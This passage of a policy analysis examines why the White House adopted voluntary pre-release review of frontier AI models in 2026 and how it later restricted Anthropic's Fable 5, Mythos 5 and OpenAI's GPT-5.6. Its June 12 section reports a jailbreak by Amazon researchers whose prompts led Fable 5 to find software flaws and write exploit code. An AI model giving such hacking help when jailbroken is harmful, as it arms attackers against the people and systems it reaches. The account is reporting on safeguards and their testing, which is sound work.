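Anthropic benefited too. A US official hostile to the company complained to Axios that it was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and conceded that this was working. The official may well have been right, but a company can also benefit from an accurate warning. GPT-5.5 soon showed that the government could not solve the problem just by settling its dispute with Anthropic.

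### From alarm to an order

The operative parts of the May draft, which Gizmodo published, and of the White House's June order deal almost entirely with cyberattacks and defenses against them, as one would expect if fear of hacking produced the policy.

Trump's order leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which Biden's order and the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan had both covered. If officials had come to worry about AI in general, they could have copied the risks listed in those documents. The omission fits better with officials frightened by one model that was good at breaking into computers.

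The Treasury's leading role, an odd choice on grounds of expertise, also makes more sense after Bessent's spring of meetings with bankers.

The order's plan for "trusted partners" also resembles Anthropic's earlier *Project Glasswing* (2026). The project gave Mythos early to a dozen organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. Officials had this working example while they were drafting the order, though the design is fairly obvious and they may have arrived at it independently.

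Officials and their allies gave the same explanation. Mitchell's sources said awareness of the risks from models like Mythos had pushed White House officials toward more intervention. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), summarizing the June order for members of Congress, cited models that can find unknown flaws and produce working attacks with little human help. A party committee will naturally choose the most respectable reason for its president's order, so its summary is weaker evidence than the order's contents.

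The review's narrow focus on cyber risks also fits other explanations. Whatever prompted the review, limiting it in this way would have made it easier for Sacks and the industry to accept. Mythos's abilities also cannot explain why the administration chose a voluntary review, because stricter measures would have been responses to Mythos too. According to Mitchell, officials had earlier considered requiring early access to new models, and some had wanted to make review a condition of government contracts.

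### What Mythos does not explain

Warnings had come before April. In February, OpenAI classified a model as "high capability" for cybersecurity for the first time, and Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws in software already in use. Anthropic had also caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool to break into roughly 30 organizations. The White House still asked Congress on March 20 not to create a new AI regulator.

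Officials may have needed a result as dramatic as the Firefox one before they would act. But Sacks's time as AI czar ended the same week as the Mythos leak, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the shift was due to the model and how much to his departure.

Canada's Finance Ministry and central bank met bank executives about Mythos on April 10, and the Bank of England planned similar talks. This supports the first part of the explanation, because Canadian and British officials were worried even though they had no stake in Washington's feuds.

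Each government's response depended heavily on its existing approach to AI safety. Britain already had an institute that tested new models, which the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week, called the only government agency Anthropic trusted with Mythos. After its tests, the institute advised organizations to install updates promptly, control who can log in and keep good records. The institute could respond to Mythos by doing more of its usual work. The Trump administration had spent a year ridiculing people who worried about AI safety, so even a modest testing program looked like a reversal.

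Trump called off the signing on May 21, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the Mythos explanation. By then officials had been discussing Mythos for about two months, and GPT-5.5 had matched it. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributed the order to concern about systems like Mythos, but a source told Axios that "the whole thing was unnecessary".

Bessent, Wiles and Vance apparently shared the alarm, but the president seemed largely unaffected by it. When reporters asked Trump about the April 17 meeting with Amodei, he replied, "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). He may have been avoiding the question, since he had banned the company's products himself. But nothing in the accounts of May 21 suggests that anyone's fear of hackers influenced him as much as the complaint that the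 order would slow American companies down.

Even the officials who were alarmed were worried partly for political reasons. Mitchell's sources said they feared AI-enabled attacks before the midterm elections in November. An attack on banks or hospitals would do as much damage in December as in October, but it would hurt the administration's party in the midterms only if it came before the vote.

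## Explanations from politics: advisers, foreign rules and voters

Tina Nguyen of The Verge attributed the administration's turn on AI oversight to two things besides Mythos. According to The Week's summary, other countries had begun to write their own AI rules, and David Sacks "was pushed out of his czar role in March", which left Silicon Valley with one less way to pitch its agenda to Trump. The Information and Platformer mentioned another cause, the public's turn against AI.

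These explanations could all be true, but they predict different things. If Sacks had been holding back a policy his colleagues already wanted, it should have appeared soon after he left, regardless of what Anthropic announced. If foreign rules mattered, an official document or decision should refer to them. If voters were behind the change, the new policy should resemble what they told pollsters they wanted.

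### Why Sacks left

Sacks himself gave a procedural reason for leaving. He told Bloomberg Television on March 26, 2026, that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, as Bose reported for Reuters. An administration official confirmed the departure to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Only days worked count toward the 130-day limit, and Sacks had not served his days consecutively, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*.

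The arithmetic is plausible, since 130 days spread over a year is two and a half days a week, and Sacks had been in the job for fourteen months.

The day count can explain why Sacks had to stop around March, but it doesn't show whether anyone tried to keep him. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, called the reasoning behind his departure a mystery, because nothing prohibits the government from extending or renewing such an appointment. Trump could also have offered Sacks a regular job, though Sacks would then probably have had to disclose his investments and perhaps sell some of them.

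Sacks next became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Michael Kratsios. Trump had planned the appointment long before, though it looks like a consolation prize. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, noted that Trump had previewed both men's roles in the order that restarted the council in early 2025. Only one of the first 13 members was a university scientist. The council can only make recommendations. Sacks said he would use the post to advise on a wider range of technology, and would keep helping to promote the legislative framework the White House had published the week before.

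There is some evidence that Sacks had lost standing. His campaign against state AI laws had annoyed many Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the proposed moratorium in 2025, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida tried to pass an AI "bill of rights". After the White House opposed the Utah safety bill, its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained of "an unelected federal bureaucrat", and some of Trump's supporters blamed Sacks for the White House's closeness to the technology industry, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

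Axios reported, though, that in mid-May the prevailing view in the White House was still that America should override most state AI laws. If the anger over that position had cost Sacks his job, one would expect the White House to have softened the policy.

Sacks had also said in March that the United States should "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran. Bose described this as a rare call by a prominent administration figure to end the war. Most voters agreed with Sacks, with 58% opposing the military action in a poll taken on March 20–23, according to Fox News (2026). Trump was presumably less pleased with the remark, but Bose did not link it to the departure, and Trump announced Sacks's council post that same week. Sacks may have been "pushed out", but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

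### Who gained influence

In mid-June, Axios reported that influence over AI was passing from Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who was about to leave, to a broader group. Its main members were Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, who did not all gain influence at the same time or for the same reason.

Bessent and Wiles were the first advisers involved. By late May, Bessent had an "outsize role" in creating the policy, according to Cai and colleagues. One of Axios's sources said companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober actor". Wiles, who shared his worries about banks, helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

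Lutnick's rise came too late to explain the review plan. Officials had once considered him out of favor, partly because he went off message in television interviews. He regained his standing by imposing export controls on Anthropic in June, after Trump had signed the executive order. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official told Axios. Lutnick had played only a minimal role in the order, according to *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, partly because CAISI, his department's testing center, already gave him early access to new models.

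TechCentral.ie describes the advisers as divided into camps. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were "AI hawks" who wanted above all to keep the technology from China. Wiles and Bessent were in the middle, and wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. The order Trump signed in June is very close to their position. Hegseth and Michael had little to do with it. *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reports that Michael was more interested in getting the Pentagon early access to models than in the order itself.

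Sacks's side still had support inside the White House. Axios wrote that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, was "carrying the torch" there for Sacks and Krishnan. Baasch had worked with them to promote federal preemption of state laws.

### Did his exit cause the shift?

Because Sacks left in the week of the Mythos leak, timing alone can't separate the two causes.

Other evidence suggests that Sacks's absence did not leave a vacuum. His opponents could have used one to change AI policy across the board, but they changed it only on the subject that Mythos had made urgent, while the White House went on opposing state laws. Krishnan and Kratsios, who largely shared Sacks's views, still had their jobs when officials drew up the plan. Bessent and Wiles, who led the push for an order, became involved because of what Mythos might do to banks, and nothing suggests that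 they had wanted to review AI models for a year and were waiting for Sacks to go.

The events of May 21 are even stronger evidence against the idea that Sacks's exit was decisive. Eight weeks after leaving office, he telephoned the president on the morning of a signing ceremony and helped stop it. Cai and colleagues reported that he told Trump the companies were already cooperating with the government, so formal reviews would slow them down for little benefit.

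Axios credits Sacks with more than the delay. A source said that he secured the 30-day window, an agreement that the order would cover only advanced models, and a voluntary framework when "some pushed to make it mandatory". He and Baasch also pushed for the sentence that rules out licensing. These claims may all come from one source who admires him, and two of the provisions he supposedly won were already in the May draft. As far as anyone has reported, officials began drafting the order after Sacks left, so he would have won any concessions without holding an office.

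This weakens the claim that his exit caused the shift and strengthens the claim that his advice mattered. After leaving, he was probably no longer present while others drafted the plan. As czar, he might have quietly stopped it before it became a full draft.

Sacks's absence may also have delayed the order. Had he helped draft it from the beginning, he might have got his 30-day window in April, and Trump might then have signed the order in May with Sacks standing behind him. Sacks praised the version he eventually got, so his departure may explain some of the chaos of May better than it explains the policy.

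### Foreign rules

Nguyen's account linked foreign pressure to the European Union's revision of its AI Act and to Iranian strikes on data centers. Both were real concerns for American technology companies, but neither is an obvious reason for the Trump administration to review new models.

The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay some of the AI Act's main requirements, so the European rules were, if anything, getting looser. The strikes are a reason to think hard about where to build data centers and how to defend them, but testing how well a model can hack doesn't protect a data center from missiles. At most, the strikes may have led officials to see AI as a national security issue, which would have made them more likely to worry about Mythos.

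Official acts give almost no support to the explanation that foreign rules caused the shift. The June order cites "national security considerations", and King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) links the order to attention to models' cyber capabilities. An administration responding to foreign rules might have matched them, or claimed that American testing made them unnecessary. Trump's officials instead pressed other countries to hold off on regulating AI at the September meeting of G20 ministers, Curi reported. Voters gave them no clear reason to do otherwise. In a May Fox News poll, 51% said the United States should coordinate AI regulations with other countries, and 49% said it should act independently.

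Foreign governments did affect the order in other ways. Britain's institute gave officials an example, but it had been testing models for years without Trump's White House copying it.

According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Bessent hoped to talk to China about a shared framework for advanced AI, but the talks were on hold until the administration settled its own policy. He would hardly be able to propose joint safeguards if his own government had just refused to adopt them. This gave him a diplomatic reason to want an order signed, though it probably mattered less to him than his fear for the banks.

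The same rivalry with China also hindered the order. Preparations for Trump's summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping took up time that officials needed for AI policy in May, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Trump then cited the American lead over China as his reason for not signing the order.

### What voters told pollsters

Americans wanted more AI regulation than the administration was offering, even before Mythos. The table below gives one question from each of six polls taken in the first half of 2026.

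Some of the pollsters had a stake in the answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which hired Morning Consult for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), campaigns for AI safeguards. The conservative Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* openly urges the White House to go further. The title of the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also makes the institute's sympathies clear. By contrast, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* comes from a university, and Fox News employs a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together.

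| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17 – March 20; 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much; among Republicans, 53% too little |
| Institute for Family Studies | May 7; 1,000 Americans | Support or oppose the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% support, 4% oppose; among Trump voters, 90% and 3% |
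| ARI | May 8–10; 750 Republican voters | Support or oppose a plan Trump is considering to test advanced AI for national security risks before release | About 76% support, 12% oppose |
| Fox News | May 15–18; 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation prioritize "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation", or innovation, even if it increases risks to the public? | 80% public interests, 19% innovation |
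| Politico | May; people who voted for Trump in 2024 | Should the federal government stay out and let the market decide, set broad principles, or regulate strictly? | 13% stay out; about three in four want principles or strict rules |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11; 1,007 likely voters | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |

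The exact percentages are not very reliable. When the Institute for Family Studies asked about the White House's proposal, nobody outside the government had seen its text, and officials had not agreed on whether it would be mandatory, so respondents were approving of safety in general.

ARI's poll also included a question that heavily favored one answer. It asked Republicans to choose between two quotations, Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook" and Bessent's "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." Bessent's was chosen by 71% and Sacks's by 12%. Another question offered a choice between a safety review like the one for new medicines and a rule that the government must approve AI systems before release. Those options are nearly the same, and anyone who wanted a lighter approach could answer only "neither", as 9% did. A fairer question included the options of voluntary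 testing and no testing standards, and 71% of these Republicans still wanted the law to require independent testing of the most advanced systems.

The AI Policy Institute tested the effect of wording by asking about oversight in eight ways. Support was highest, at 78%, when the alternative was no regulation. It was lowest, at 59%, for national security testing of the most capable models, the option closest to what Trump had just ordered. The institute used volunteers from online panels, a weaker method than Fox's random selection from a list of voters, but the two polls agree on the general direction.

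Voters are less united when a question mentions China. Politico asked Trump's voters to choose between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Those who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters put safety first. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research in early April preferred stricter rules, even at some risk to America's lead in AI.

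### Did the polls move the White House?

By late February some Republican officials feared that AI could hurt the party in the midterm elections, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump’s AI embrace faces backlash from his own base* (2026). In May an Economist/YouGov poll found that 68% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, as Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported. Trump's approval had fallen to 39%, the lowest Fox News had recorded in his second term. With elections approaching, he had reason to look for popular policies, and Wiles had learned over her career to notice them.

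But public opinion can't by itself explain why officials changed course when they did. When the Annenberg survey ended on March 20, a majority of Republicans were already telling pollsters that the government had done too little. That same day, the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI development and to create no new AI regulator. Officials changed course only a few weeks later.

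The White House also continued to ignore voters where it disagreed with them. It kept its policy of overriding state AI laws, although only 16% of likely voters and 20% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

The June order also doesn't look designed to please these voters. They preferred mandatory review, but Trump made it voluntary. The Institute for Family Studies found that nearly as many people wanted the government to evaluate AI's effects on children and families (87%) as on national security (88%), yet the order's review covers only hacking. The order also doesn't address jobs or electricity bills, two of the complaints that had turned people against AI.

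It's not clear that Trump could have gained many votes this way. In a May CBS News survey, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 whom they trusted most to regulate AI, only 11% chose the president, less than half the share that chose the technology industry. Feiner, in *AI backlash is coming for elections*, also thought it unclear how worries about AI would affect the midterms. Voters who fear AI may still choose candidates based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

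Public opinion most likely made the review politically safe. Officials who wanted it for other reasons could tell Trump that his own voters would not object. No published account describes a poll changing his mind.

### The Bannon letter

Some of Trump's allies asked for much more than he was considering. In mid-May, more than 60 of them, including his former chief strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter organized by Humans First, a conservative group suspicious of AI. They asked Trump for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. They compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and accused unnamed "elites" of experimenting on the public, according to Axios.

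The signers were an unusual coalition. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, so they made up more than half the list. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years, and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies.

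Toscano also co-authored his institute's poll. The Future of Life Institute published another on May 22, in which 79% of Republicans favored government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, Kahn reported. Because the letter and some of the polls came from the same few organizations, they aren't independent signs of a revolt on the right. There is other evidence of a revolt, though. Bannon had been warning his large audience about AI and jobs for more than a year, and the Fox News and Annenberg polls, which these groups had no part in, found similar opinions.

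The letter came too late to have caused the review plan. Humans First sent it on Friday, May 15, eleven days after the New York Times reported the plan. By then, even the officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea that the government should approve models. Six days later, Trump refused to sign an order far weaker than the one the letter requested.

The letter's narrower effect was to make it harder for Sacks and his allies to keep presenting oversight as an obsession of left-leaning "doomers", because Bannon was now demanding government approval in the name of America First.

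### What the AI companies wanted

The companies building the most capable models mostly favored the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support before May 21. After Trump signed it, Anthropic called it "an important step" and promised to help put it into practice.

The companies may have acted partly out of civic duty, but they also had good commercial reasons. The government was already intervening without published rules. Platformer reported that when Anthropic wanted to extend access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds and also said it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve government customers as well, which Anthropic denied. A review with a fixed time limit, even an annoying one, is easier to plan a product launch around than objections like these.

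OpenAI's proposals fit this motive. In June it published a blueprint for federal regulation in which a government body would evaluate frontier models but could not block their release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, wanted CAISI to run the evaluations because the company already had a close relationship with it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Lehane also worried that the order did not make clear how closely the National Security Agency would scrutinize a model.

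The industry disagreed about the details. One person told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had pushed for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, the opposite of what Lehane wanted. Not every company wanted an order, and Sacks was voicing real complaints when he called Trump.

JD Vance had warned in Paris that big companies ask for safety rules to hold back smaller ones. There is less reason than usual to suspect that here, because the review applies only to models with exceptional hacking ability. The burden would fall first on the leading companies, and a start-up with an ordinary model would be unaffected. The leaders might still gain later if customers came to distrust any model that the government had not tested.

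Officials had already raised the plan when the companies responded to it, so the companies did not start the policy. They seem to have had the most influence at the end. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump approved the 30-day version because he felt enough of the industry supported it. That account is the most direct published evidence of why he signed.

### Ranking the explanations

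Fear of hacking after Mythos is still the best explanation for why the White House took up pre-release review at all. The order's text and meetings that officials held in public view support it, while the political explanations rely mostly on anonymous sources or coincidences of timing.

Many sources agree that Bessent and Wiles pushed for the order and that Sacks got it delayed and then shortened. The claim that Sacks's departure in March caused the shift is much weaker, because he kept his access to Trump and the White House kept most of his policies.

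The companies' wish for a predictable process ranks third. It explains well why Trump signed in June, but it can't explain why the plan existed in early May. Voters rank below the companies because, despite excellent evidence of what they wanted, very little connects their opinions to any decision Trump made. Foreign rules come last because the administration's clearest response to other countries' AI regulation was to ask them to stop.

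## How the government treated new models after June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models off the market. Two weeks after that, the White House got OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model to about 20 customers. Officials used other means in both cases because the voluntary review process did not exist yet.

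When the White House objected to wider access to the first Mythos model, it was concerned about the 50 existing users as well as 111 planned ones, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Ground News' *Claude Explains Why "Claude Fable 5 Is Currently Unavailable"*.

### The June 12 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners, for defensive security work. A way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") might give the public hacking abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for those partners.

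At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

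Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard about a jailbreak. It later identified the source as researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

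Anthropic considered this trivial. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back, but the government could check these specific claims. The company also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

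Officials could have replied that the same technique might also unlock something dangerous, since the model behind Fable 5 was much better at hacking than the older models. Anthropic said the technique had not unlocked anything that only a Mythos-level model could do.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If true, that would explain why the directive was about foreigners, even though Americans could use the jailbreak too. But Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique, which suggests that the jailbreak mattered.

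### How an export rule can stop a release at home

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has done this fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying certain Chinese customers. It had never done anything as broad as requiring a license for every foreigner in the world.

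The rules can also apply inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law can treat that as an export to the person's home country (a "deemed export"). For example, if an Indian engineer on a temporary visa used Fable 5 in San Francisco, Commerce could call it an export to India.

American citizens could legally have kept using Fable 5, but the rule took effect immediately, on a Friday evening. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it had no time to check all their nationalities. Some of the people who built and maintained the models were also foreign nationals. The rule therefore had the effect of a recall. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have set up nationality checks and kept its American customers.

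It is doubtful that this was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Fable 5's users send questions and get answers but never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that users can extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules don't treat handing over an ordinary finished computer program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to the source code.

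Lutnick also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to people from every country.

Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make something on the export control list. That would justify blocking certain answers better than it would justify restricting a whole model.

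Trump's earlier deregulation had weakened the legal case for the directive. Commerce had rescinded the AI diffusion rule, which would have put the weights of powerful models on the export control list. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Their legality may therefore stay unresolved until Commerce tries to impose similar controls again.

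### The protest and the reversal

On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the directive, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. More than 100 security executives and experts backed the letter, saying the restriction could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

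The June order was supposed to get powerful models to defenders early, but some of those defenders were now complaining that the government had taken one away. Their opposition is not surprising, because security companies want the best tools for their own business.

At first, officials told Wired that Anthropic would have to make sure nobody could get around Fable's guardrails, and security experts replied that this can't be done, according to the Wired summary on Ground News. Anthropic had made the same point, adding that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier models.

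Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reported that on June 26 Lutnick eased the block by allowing a list of named organizations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, because he had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

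Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of technology reaching people who should not have it (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on July 1, after almost 19 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW.

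Anthropic's list of commitments was longer. For models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, it promised the government expanded early access to the models and their safeguards. It also offered staff to work alongside the government's testers, computing power for their research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, and all of it resembles what the June order invites companies to do voluntarily. But Anthropic made these promises while negotiating the return of its newest product, so they are poor evidence of what companies would offer freely.

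### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and chief executive Sam Altman had discussed the model at the White House in early June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that Cairncross's office and Michael Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, but by Kevin Hassett's account, Mythos was an earlier case, in April.

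Nobody has reported that OpenAI received an order like Anthropic's, but the company complied and opened a limited preview on June 26. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI put this more gently in its announcement, writing that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". It added that it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch.

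On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release of GPT-5.6. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model widely the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

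The official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But Altman had said that the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could, which suggests that the decision was not OpenAI's alone.

#### Was it a grudge against Anthropic?

Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its fight with the Pentagon. That fight is less convincing as a full explanation because the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 13 days, even though OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration.

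The government still treated the two companies unequally. It issued Anthropic a binding order without warning three days after launch, but sent OpenAI a request before launch. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, GPT-5.5 could do everything described in the Amazon report, yet it stayed on the market. The Pentagon dispute may have made officials more willing to coerce Anthropic. They also may not have needed to coerce OpenAI, because everyone had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

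### The review framework

The June order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary review process. They finished around then, and on August 4 the White House went through the result with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended such meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

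If that description is accurate, the framework's "state-of-the-art" standard changes as the field advances, unlike the order's threshold of hacking ability. The framework might not cover a model in 2028 that it would have covered in 2026. A changing standard is closer to what David Sacks said officials had agreed on in June.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, although the order made no such exception. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. Commerce could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have already copied, so review before release would be most useful for open models. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open models.

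The exemption may reflect how the framework works. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", but "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

#### Why keep it secret?

The framework is not classified, unlike the test and the threshold. An official told The Next Web that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was refusing to publish the framework more than explaining why. The argument for keeping the test questions secret doesn't apply to the steps, deadlines and definitions.

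OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to many more companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials also told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework, even though they would not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies had also complained, and that critics feared the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

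The government had also become more secretive about its existing tests, though it continued to run them. A week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*).

The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on September 10. In October, Curi's sources said that Commerce had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. So the three leading American developers were taking part in a process whose rules their customers and most of their competitors could not read.

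### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare on October 13. He asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He had made the case in more detail in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. There he conceded that no single step creates a licensing system, but argued that the steps together amount to one.

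His first and strongest premise is that the government can remove a model from the market, because it has already done so. The legal doubts matter less than one might expect, because a company that wins in court a year later has still lost a year of sales.

Conner argues that the threat of being treated like Anthropic made OpenAI comply. He is certain that OpenAI noticed what had happened to Anthropic, and it almost certainly did. But OpenAI had started showing GPT-5.6 to officials well before June 12 and already thought it might have to stagger the release, so some delay was possible even without the threat. The threat better explains why OpenAI accepted much harsher limits than it had expected.

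Conner next treats the July 8 "green light" as government approval for a public release, in other words, a license. The White House denies giving any approval, but its denial is about what the law requires and doesn't address Conner's claim about what a sensible company would dare to do.

According to Conner, the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, all without authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. His example is a president who secretly makes the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. The secrecy is well documented, but Conner overstates the president's control. Under the June order, companies help choose the trusted partners, and three companies commented on the framework before officials finished it.

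#### The administration's answer

The administration says review is voluntary and cites the June order's disclaimer to that effect. Conner calls the June 12 directive a "stark contradiction" of that disclaimer. The directive contradicts the disclaimer's spirit but not its wording, which left export control law unchanged. The disclaimer is therefore true, but a company can't use it to determine whether it can safely release a model.

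Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who became vice chair of Trump's AI task force in the fall, has since said publicly that the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. This explicit threat makes it difficult to call the scheme voluntary.

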